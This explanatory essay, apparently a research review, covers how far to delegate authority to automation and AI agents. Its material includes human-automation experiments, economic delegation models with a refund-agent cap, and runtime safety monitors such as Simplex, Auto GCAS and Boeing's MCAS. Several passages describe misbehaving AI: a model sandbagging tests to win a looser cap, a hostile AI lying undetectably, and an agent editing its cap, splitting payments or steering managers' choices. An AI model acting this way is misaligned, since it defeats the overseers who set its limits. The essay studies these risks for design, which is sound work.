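| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average because perfect automation steered for three-quarters of the drive, but it also had the largest deviations. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a deviation of 3.14 metres put most of the car outside it. A company that looked only at the average would have chosen the arrangement most likely to send a car off the road. By the researchers' strict test, the largest deviation differed significantly between the forced and backup conditions, but not between the forced and manual conditions.

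Backup also had the drawback that participants looked away from the road more than they did when driving manually, apparently because they trusted the automation to take over. This did no harm in the simulator, where there was no other traffic and the automation never failed. The forced condition was also harsher than necessary, since the physical steering wheel was not always centred when the driver got control back.

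The forced condition resembled a design already in use. Cabrall and colleagues found that cars on sale in 2017 with automated steering and speed control commonly responded to an inattentive driver by handing back control, to stop drivers from relying too much on the automation. This did not work in the simulator, where participants seemed to look away slightly more in the forced condition than in the manual one.

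Handing a task back helped in the 1996 experiment, and the different result here is probably due to timing. Parasuraman and colleagues returned the engine task on a schedule, for ten minutes, so that people could practise. The forced condition returned the steering when the driver was least able to do it. In a refund system, the equivalent mistake would be to send more tickets to a reviewer who has stopped reading them. Programmers who approve an agent's permission prompts without reading them are in much the same position as the driver with the CD.

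### A trigger based on brain signals

If timing matters this much, a system that senses overload directly would be useful. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tried this in simulated air traffic control. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The participants were 12 students near the end of a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

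The researchers recorded each student in three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of heavy traffic to set a personal threshold for the EEG index. In these recordings, the method distinguished easy from heavy traffic with about 75% accuracy. Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios that began easy and ended hard. In one, the radar screen changed whenever the EEG index, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above the threshold. It then showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted whichever aircraft was speaking on the radio, and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

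The changes came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic, as intended (*p* = 0.04). Students also responded faster in the scenario with the changes (*p* = 0.045), and the EEG index was lower in the hard part (*p* = 0.04). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and these three are just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.068), although the researchers cite them as confirmation in their discussion.

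A bigger problem is that the experiment had no condition in which the helpful changes were always on. It only compared a screen that sometimes changed with one that never did. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might help regardless of what triggers it, so the experiment shows that brain signals can trigger the aid, but not that this is better than leaving it on. There is some evidence on that question from a different aid. Hilburn and colleagues had found in 1997 that software for planning descents reduced controllers' workload more when it was available only in heavy traffic than when it was always available.

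### Four stages instead of one scale

The changes on the radar screen affected what the controllers saw. The controllers still made every decision, and the computer could not direct an aircraft. This arrangement is hard to describe with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of 1978, because they treat a task as one decision that a person and a computer share.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that divides a task into four stages, which Inagaki also sets out:

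1. Acquiring information
2. Analysing it
3. Selecting a decision
4. Carrying out the action

Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In the refund system, software can fetch the order and the payment record without asking anyone, and a model can analyse the complaint. For claims above $500, a person makes the decision, and software then makes the payment. The cap has no place on the 1978 scale, but here it fits between the third and fourth stages, where it blocks certain actions regardless of how they were chosen.

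The model of stages also shows a weakness in giving people the final decision. Reviewers who see only an AI's summary of a complaint have full authority at the third stage, but the first two stages determine what information they have. If the summary omits that the customer has asked for the same refund twice, the reviewers may approve it in good faith.

A committee of the US National Research Council used the four stages to consider how far to automate air traffic control. It recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most of the decisions. Pilots already carried out those decisions, leaving much of the work to the autopilot.

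Even a single procedure may have no best level of automation. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of the response to a burst tube in a nuclear power plant's steam generator. The plant's staff completed the steps fastest on average at level 6, where the computer acts unless a person stops it in time. Their mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs them. To choose a level from these results, an engineer has to decide whether speed or workload matters more.

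### Eighteen experiments and an objection

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or covered later stages. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation (from −1 to +1) between the degree of automation and how well people performed.

More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. In six experiments that moved from automating analysis to automating the choice of action, the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious.

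The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, according to the values the meta-analysis lists for each.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to applying such results to complex work at all. Most of the 18 experiments had students doing laboratory tasks that they could learn in a few hours. Only four used other participants. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of these, got worse in another and showed no clear difference in the remaining two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Automation made no difference to the operators' performance or workload, and it improved their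 awareness of what was going on, which the lumberjack effect predicts should get worse.

They also report that practitioners have tried the levels and abandoned them. Several airlines began with policies that defined strict levels of cockpit automation. After some experience, they decided that no such levels existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways. The airlines then let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

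Five contrary experiments do not prove that the lumberjack effect disappears in complex work. A zero in these comparisons means researchers found no statistically significant difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one. But the objection removes most of the support for applying the averages to a power plant or an airline. It is also relevant to adaptive automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning were not writing about. Hilburn and colleagues studied air traffic controllers, but in the four main experiments described here, the participants closest to real practitioners were pilots from a university and trainee controllers, and most of the simulators were simple.

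### Automation whose skill stayed the same

These experiments moved authority back and forth between people and machines within minutes, and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout. The longest of the four main experiments, from 1996, lasted 90 minutes. A company deciding whether to raise a refund cap after three years has a different problem, because both the model and the reviewers have changed.

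The 1996 result could become more or less important as models improve. If a model's error rate on refund approvals falls from 2% to 0.5%, a reviewer who checks them will encounter an error in about one of every 200 approvals instead of one of every 50. Staying alert is harder when errors are rare, so regular practice might matter more. But there would also be fewer errors to catch, and at some point the practice would no longer be worth the effort. Parasuraman and colleagues could not have found that point, because their automation did not improve.

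Much of what they and Cabrall and colleagues learned is about the limits of human attention, so it applies to the person in a refund system but not to the code that enforces the cap. Unlike a driver who looks up from a CD to find the car drifting, code does not need time to work out what is happening when it takes over. If the gateway refuses three of an agent's requests in a row, the harness could cut the agent's limit from $500 to $100 at once. The harness would still need a sensible threshold, and a gap before it restored the old limit, for the same reasons that Rouse's copilot did.

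Choosing the trigger might be harder with AI models than it was with people. A flight simulator registers a missed engine failure within seconds, but a shop may not learn for weeks that it refunded a fraudster. A limit based on the model's measured error rate would therefore adjust late. Critical events are more promising triggers because code can immediately detect a new payment account or a sudden run of large claims.

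Tasks in these experiments also moved routinely in both directions, whereas a company that raises a cap may have no procedure for lowering it. The behavior of Montgomery's students suggests what happens when taking a task back depends on someone remembering to do it. Each increase could expire after, say, six months unless someone renews it, but none of these experiments tested anything like that. They also didn't test how to revise a trigger when the automation improves, a decision that comes up each time a company installs a new model.

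## 1977 to 2008: Economic theory of how much discretion to allow

A company that installs a better model has to decide how far to move the limits on the model's authority. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1970s, usually with an employee in place of the model. A division manager often knows better than the firm's owners which investments are worth making, but may want to spend too much because spending makes the division bigger. Some firms therefore let managers approve projects up to a certain size and leave larger ones to their superiors.

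Bengt Holmström set out the problem in a 1977 doctoral dissertation at Stanford and in *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. A principal has the right to decide but cannot observe the facts, while an agent knows the facts but wants something slightly different. (In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, whether a person, a firm or an AI model.) The principal cannot steer the agent with payments. It can only fix a set of permitted choices in advance and let the agent pick from it.

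Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, credit Holmström with proving that a best range of permitted choices exists, but not with finding it. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they described the best set of choices, which need not be a single range. They found that a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

### The best cap for an agent that overpays

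Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The agent sees the right amount but prefers to pay that amount plus a bias *b*, perhaps because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error.

Under a cap *c*, the agent pays what it wants whenever the right amount is below *c* − *b*. Each of these payments is too large by *b* and costs *b*². In all other cases it pays exactly *c*. Averaging over all the cases gives an expected loss of

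(*c* − *b*)*b*² + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

Raising the cap changes this loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. That is the best cap, and its expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

This result also follows without calculus. When the agent pays the full cap, the shop can infer only that the right amount is between *c* − *b* and 1. The best single payment for those cases is the midpoint of that range, which equals the cap only when *c* is 1 − *b*.

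With *b* = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, or $900. The agent overpays by $100 whenever the right refund is below $800, and pays $900 whenever it is higher. The expected loss is 0.0087, which is 13% less than the 0.0100 without a cap. Paying every customer $500 would give an expected loss of 0.0833. With *b* = 0.25, the best cap falls to $750 and the expected loss is 0.0417, a third less than the 0.0625 without a cap.

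At *b* = 0.5, the best cap is $500. The agent wants to pay every customer at least that much, so it always pays exactly $500 and its knowledge goes unused. For any bias of 0.5 or more, the shop should allow no discretion and pay a flat $500. Alonso and Matouschek show that complete freedom is never best in this model, because even a slightly biased agent would sometimes pay more than $1,000, the most any customer is owed.

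Under this cap, nobody decides the larger claims, so a customer owed $1,000 loses $100. In the earlier refund example, a person decides claims above the $500 cap. If that person is competent, a low cap does less harm because the shop can still pay large refunds correctly.

### When a simple cap is not the best rule

The formula depends on all amounts being equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a cap does worse than a short list. In terms of refunds, suppose half the customers are owed $400 and the other half $900, and the agent wants to pay each customer $100 too much. If the shop permits only those two amounts, the agent picks the correct one each time, because the other is much further from what it wants. Under the best cap, $900, the agent still pays $500 to customers owed $400.

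Jia also considers a principal who knows only the average case and wants to guard against the worst distribution with that average. If the average is larger than the bias, the best rule is to draw a cap at random and tell it to the agent before the agent chooses. This does better than any fixed cap because no single distribution is the worst for every possible cap. But Alonso and Matouschek found that simple caps are best for almost all common distributions if the bias is small enough.

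Limits on totals can also preserve discretion that separate limits would remove. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions with the same bias in both. If the bias is at least half the range, the best separate limits leave no discretion. A joint budget leaves some discretion, because an agent that wants to give each of two customers $500 too much still knows which is owed more. This is another argument for running totals like those in AWS's access rules.

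### Capability relative to bias

So far the agent has known the right amount exactly. To represent a less capable agent, suppose it reads the facts correctly in a share *w* of cases. In the rest, its reading is unrelated to the truth, and it cannot tell which cases those are. A sensible agent would then move every estimate towards the average. With *w* = 0.4, a reading of $1,000 becomes an estimate of $700. The agent's estimates cover a range of width *w* centred on 1/2, so *w* measures how well it can tell cases apart. This is a simple, unpublished extension of the standard case.

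The top of the range is now 1/2 + *w*/2 instead of 1, and the same derivation gives a best cap of 1/2 + *w*/2 − *b*. Discretion is worthwhile only if *w* is greater than 2*b*. Otherwise the shop should pay everyone $500.

| Capability *w* | Bias *b* | Best cap | Share of cases in which the agent pays what it wants | Reduction in loss compared with a flat $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% | 8% |
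| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Doubling capability from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the cap from $600 to $800 if the bias stays the same, but only to $700 if the bias also doubles. If the bias quadruples, the more capable agent should have no discretion. The limit therefore depends on bias as well as capability. The ratio of bias to capability determines whether to allow any discretion and how often the cap should leave the agent free. When discretion is allowed, that share of cases is 1 − 2*b*/*w*. The first and third rows have the same ratio, so the agent is free equally often in both.

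By contrast, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users delegate a task whenever the AI's error on it is below a fixed level, so they would delegate every task to a sufficiently accurate AI. That is reasonable if the AI's only fault is inaccuracy, but the model doesn't cover an agent that knows the right refund and pays more anyway.

The extension also has limits. Alonso and Matouschek show that when cases are not equally likely, an agent with more private information should sometimes get less discretion. Capability and bias probably also vary between tasks, so one cap for everything a model does would be crude. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly draws on organisational theory to argue that oversight should vary with the task. A more capable agent may also face different decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues,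 2025) calls this the agent's "reach" and gives the example of an AI whose options include sophisticated manipulation. Such an agent could cause harm that its accuracy on refunds would not predict.

### Setting the cap by a test score

If the right cap depends on capability, an obvious policy is to test each model and set its cap by its score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines such policies, which resemble the leading AI companies' published deployment rules. The paper defines capability as the highest action an agent can take, and assumes that a model can hide ability but cannot fake it.

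Setting caps by test score works if more capable models are less biased, because better models then get looser caps and no model gains by doing badly on the test. If more capable models are more biased, the ideal cap may fall as capability rises. A strong model could then get a looser cap by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. In this case, a single cap for all models does as well as any policy based on scores.

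This result applies to a model that anticipates how its score will affect its permissions and acts on that. A company whose models don't do this could still learn from the test. But the result is a reason to be careful with a rule that automatically tightens limits on high scorers.

### When nobody knows the bias

The standard case assumes that the principal knows the bias, *b*. Herrmann and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for AI, and there is evidence that people misjudge the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people projected human preferences, and their own, onto AI. A manager who does this will tend to underestimate the bias.

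Bergemann and colleagues show that when a principal is uncertain about an upward bias with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *s*²), provided the bias is not too large. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the mean is still 0.1, but the cap falls from $900 to about $859. Measuring a model's bias more precisely can therefore justify a looser limit even if the model doesn't change.

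Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that uncertainty can instead justify more discretion, even allowing actions that are never best for the principal. The results probably differ because Bergemann and colleagues average over biases that all point upward, while Alonso and colleagues guard against the worst case over broad classes of preferences.

An AI might also want to do harm, rather than just want slightly too much. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who uses an AI's advice to choose patients for a risky treatment, without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile. The designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. Some attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and in the worst case everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the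 larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie and treats only patients who don't need it.

The remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% need treatment and the AI can single out just 1% of patients, it can cause at most 1% to receive treatment wrongly. But a helpful AI can then do little good. A designer who cares enough about the worst case should give the AI no information, however capable it is. For a refund agent, the corresponding limit would be on the number of customers it handles, which a cap on each payment does not restrict.

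Herrmann and colleagues also argue that delegating every decision that might come up requires nearly perfect alignment. If an agent handles only a particular kind of task, its accuracy can outweigh significant misalignment, much as people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

### When the agent can move the bound

The derivation also assumes that the agent stays within the cap. An agent that can edit the cap, or pay $400 three times, has more discretion than the formula allows. Finding out whether stronger models do such things requires testing them.

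An agent may also gain influence without breaking any rule. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this to AI systems that choose which options managers see, and argues that such a system can gain real authority even if managers approve every decision. If the shop bases its cap on reports the refund agent writes, the agent may influence the cap.

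The shop, as principal, also has to respect the bound. When an agent with a known bias of $100 pays $600, the shop can work out that the right amount was $500 and will be tempted to take $100 back. An agent that expects this will start to inflate its payments, so the shop can no longer learn the right amount from them. Alonso and Matouschek show that a principal who cannot resist overruling the agent may have to offer a short list of amounts instead of a range. Putting the cap in code makes it easier for the shop to leave the agent's permitted choices alone, although whoever controls the code can still change the cap.

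When bias is mild and losses are ordinary, a failed cap does little harm. At a bias of *b* = 0.1, losing the cap entirely raises the expected loss only from 0.0087 to 0.0100. Failure matters far more when exceeding the cap can cause exceptional harm.

### When one mistake can be disastrous

Squared errors make large mistakes worse than small ones, but they don't allow for a threshold above which the damage jumps. Suppose that any refund above $600 breaches the terms of the shop's bank loan, and that the agent doesn't account for this. Its bias is still 0.1. Under any cap above $600, it will breach the terms whenever it estimates the right refund at more than $500, which is half the time.

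Without the loan terms, an agent with *w* = 0.8 should have a cap of $800. Raising the cap from $600 to $800 reduces the ordinary expected loss by 0.0083. Since the agent would breach the terms in half of all cases, an extra loss of more than 0.0167 per breach makes $600 the better cap. For a perfectly informed agent, with *w* = 1, the extra loss has to exceed 0.036, which is about the loss from a $190 mistake. Above that level, even a perfectly informed agent should not have a cap higher than $600, and a weak agent might need a lower one.

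Better alignment would not justify a higher cap either. An agent that gave the loan as much weight as the shop does would stop at $600 without a cap, so the shop would lose nothing by keeping it. In this respect, the cap resembles the 1951 rule against assigning two aircraft to the same space. But if the bank relaxed its terms to allow refunds of up to $700, the shop would have a reason to reconsider the cap, even with the same model.

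## 1988 to 2020: Hard limits in aircraft and other controlled machines

The $600 cap depends on the terms of a loan, so it stays right however well the agent judges refunds. Aircraft have many limits like this. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and a pilot's skill doesn't change that angle. For decades, airline pilots stayed within such limits mostly through training, attention and warnings, but in 1988 Airbus put the limits into software.

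### Airbus and Boeing

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls and full flight envelope protection. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electronic signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. In normal operation, however far the pilot moves the stick, the A320's computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising its nose above 30 degrees or stalling. With the flaps up, they also limit the load to 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the aircraft's weight.

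Boeing chose softer limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, which entered service in 1995. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears the edge of its flight envelope, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

Airbus reasons that startled pilots overreact. With a hard limit, they can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get the strongest response the aircraft can safely produce, without having to judge where the limit is. Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have the final say, even if using it damages the aircraft.

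Supporters of Boeing's view point to a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice what an A320 would allow. The aircraft lost parts of its tail, but everyone on board survived. Airbus's defenders can reply that a bank limit would probably have stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Both arguments seem sound, because a bank limit prevents some emergencies but a load limit can make others harder to escape.

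The load limit is also more cautious than the angle-of-attack limit. A pilot gains nothing by exceeding the stalling angle. But certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, or 3.75 g for an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit, and a skilled pilot might have a good reason to use that margin.

Airbus's approach had its best-known test in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. In the last seconds he held the stick fully back without risking a stall, because the flight software prevented one. All 155 people aboard survived. Investigators found that a damping feature in the same software had kept the nose from rising quite as far as the wing would have allowed, which made the touchdown slightly harder than it might have been.

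Software limits also depend on sensors. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent out false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. In response, the protection software twice pitched the aircraft nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, another A330, and its computers switched to a backup mode without stall protection. One pilot held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots who are used to a hard limit may be least prepared to fly safely when it switches off.

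### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Envelope protection restricts a person, but in the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute worked on a way to restrict software that nobody could fully verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted control systems that owners could keep changing without making them unsafe. Sha published the best-known account of the resulting design, called Simplex, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

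Sha illustrated the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting routine may contain errors, while a slow one is simple enough to prove correct. The system runs the fast routine, checks the result, and uses the slow one if the check fails. The final list is correct whatever the fast routine does. Sha pointed out that this would remain true even if a person did the sorting.

Checking the result is enough for a list, which does no harm until somebody uses it. A vehicle that has hit a wall cannot start again with a slower method, so a monitor has to step in while recovery is still possible. A Simplex system has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers have verified, a monitor and a switch. In the version that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, they work like this:

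1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more short interval and the simple controller then took over.
3. If the machine would stay safe, the action goes ahead.
4. If it would not, the switch gives control to the simple controller immediately.

Many designs hand control back once the machine has recovered.

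*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two terms. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable region is a smaller set of admissible states, from which the simple controller can guarantee that the machine will stay in the region. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

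The proof of safety assumes that the machine starts in the recoverable region. During each interval, either the monitor has confirmed that the machine will still be in the region at the end, or the simple controller is in charge and keeps it there. The machine therefore never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller makes its decisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such designs, notes that this controller could be a human pilot, a neural network or ordinary complex software. Engineers can also replace it with a better one without redoing the proof, an advantage *S3A* (2012) mentions.

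### Forty-two metres

Consider a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.1 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *a*, the distance it needs is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The vehicle covers 2 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch when the obstacle is 42 metres away. A more capable main controller doesn't change this distance, because it is no longer in control after the switch.

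Other changes do affect it:

| Change | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| None | 42 m |
| A much better main controller | 42 m |
| A wet road that halves the braking rate | 82 m |
| A speed of 30 m/s | 93 m |
| A delay of 0.6 seconds | 52 m |
| An obstacle approaching at 20 m/s | 124 m |

A monitor that still switched at 42 metres on the wet road would let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even though its code was working as intended.

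The first row also assumes that the vehicle holds a steady speed during the delay. If the main controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² in that tenth of a second, the monitor has to switch at 43.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the usual remedy of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step. The margin depends on what the main controller can physically do, even if it is unlikely to do it.

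A new kind of action can cause a worse problem. Suppose an update lets the main controller change lanes, while the monitor still measures only the distance to the obstacle in the current lane. The vehicle could then move into a lane where a lorry is stopped 15 metres ahead. Adjusting the 42 metres would not fix this, because the monitor does not check the lane the vehicle is moving into. Engineers would have to recalculate the recoverable region for a vehicle that can move sideways.

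The limit also prevents more useful manoeuvres as the driver becomes more skilled. An expert driver could sometimes wait until 25 metres and steer around the obstacle, but the monitor prevents this. If braking were the only way to avoid a collision, no driver could stop in less than 40 metres. Because steering is also possible, the 42-metre limit depends partly on what engineers have managed to verify. They could relax it by verifying a simple controller that steers, but a better main controller would not justify relaxing it.

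The recoverable region is much harder to find in real machines than in this example. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists variants of Simplex, each needing its own calculation, for machines whose behaviour engineers know only approximately and for networks that delay commands. The problem is still open, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule can be only as good as the description of the region it relies on.

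The guarantee also fails if the monitor or the simple controller fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that in the original design, a fault in the operating system could crash either one and leave the machine unprotected. A later version moved both onto a separate chip. In *S3A*, the monitor also watched for signs that malware had infected the complex controller, as well as for physical danger.

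### Ground-collision avoidance

Engineers now call the general approach run-time assurance, since the system enforces safety while it runs instead of relying only on tests beforehand. It interests aviation regulators because conventional certification methods cannot fully verify a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school of thought, in which most of the safety evidence must come from the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. An aircraft can then carry an advanced controller that could not be certified on its own. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a drone standard that follows this approach, and in 2021 extended it to other aircraft. Some developers of self-driving cars put similar checking layers around their driving models.

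The design has saved lives in fighter aircraft. F-16 pilots can fly into the ground if they lose consciousness in a hard turn or concentrate too closely on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the Air Force and NASA.

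The system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The height needed to recover grows with the square of the aircraft's speed, as braking distance does. The system waits this long because pilots often fly low on purpose. One design rule listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen.

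Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two pages date from different times. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. All these figures come from organisations that built the system, and a count of successes doesn't show how often it failed or interfered with pilots. But some individual cases leave little doubt that it worked. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who had passed out from the g-forces when the system pulled the aircraft up.

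Auto GCAS therefore protects a pilot whose skill can fall from expert to nothing within seconds, and it does not need to measure that skill. Pilots can override it, as they can the limits on a Boeing 777. The override reduces safety little in the cases that matter most, because an unconscious pilot will not press the button.

### How MCAS gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was ordinary software, with no AI, and had a hard limit on how far it could move part of the tail. Boeing raised the limit more than fourfold during development. MCAS played a central part in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The software worked as programmed, but a faulty sensor was feeding it false readings.

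Boeing added MCAS because without it the MAX might have failed handling requirements in certain steep turns at high speed. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, describes how the limit on this movement changed. In late 2012 MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the MAX handled near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and set the limit there at 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit rose only to 0.65 degrees.

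Official accounts seem to conflict over whether Boeing reassessed the danger. KNKT reports that it did. Boeing's pilots tried an unwanted activation at low speed in a simulator and rated it "minor". Boeing kept the more serious rating of "major" from its earlier high-speed tests because the limit at high speed had hardly changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA, the US aviation authority and nine other aviation authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that contained only high-speed values.

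Boeing re-rated the severity of an unwanted activation but didn't update its fuller assessment of how the system could fail, because it considered the high-speed case the critical one. The ratings were also incomplete, because in the 2012 simulator tests Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause that movement. In a real flight, such a reading would also set off warnings and shake the control column. The joint review found that Boeing had not adequately considered how these effects might distract the crew.

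### The four-second pilot

The ratings also depended on pilots correcting the problem. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement within one second and respond within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could handle.

Under the original limit, the stabiliser would have stopped by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot's assumed response. Under the new limit, it could keep moving for more than nine seconds, so at low speed the pilot was now expected to stop it before the limit did.

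The joint review found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four seconds. The three-second part dates from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. As automation became more reliable, people paid less attention to it, so an assumption that may once have been reasonable became less so. In a NASA study that the review cites, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even to events they expected. In the braking example, increasing the delay from 0.1 to 4 seconds would move the switching point from 42 metres to 120.

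*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Boeing simulator session in November 2012. A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, because no rule specifically required it to.

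Another gap was that the limit applied to each activation separately. According to the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft, MCAS reset whenever the pilot released the electric trim switch, and it could push the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would undo each before the next. Like the shop's cap on each refund, the limit needed a running total alongside it. Even at 0.6 degrees each, five uncorrected movements add up to 3 degrees.

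Boeing had earlier built a more restrained version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. The House committee found that this version could move the stabiliser only once per activation, used at least two sensors and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### Who knew about the new limit

MCAS only partly fits the definition of authority creep. The increase to 2.5 degrees was a single large step, and senior managers approved it at a meeting on 30 March 2016. But nobody reviewed the whole system after it had become able to make larger movements, operate over a wider range of speeds and activate repeatedly, all while relying on one sensor. The chair of the joint review described its evolution "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and asked whether poor communication had hidden the consequences.

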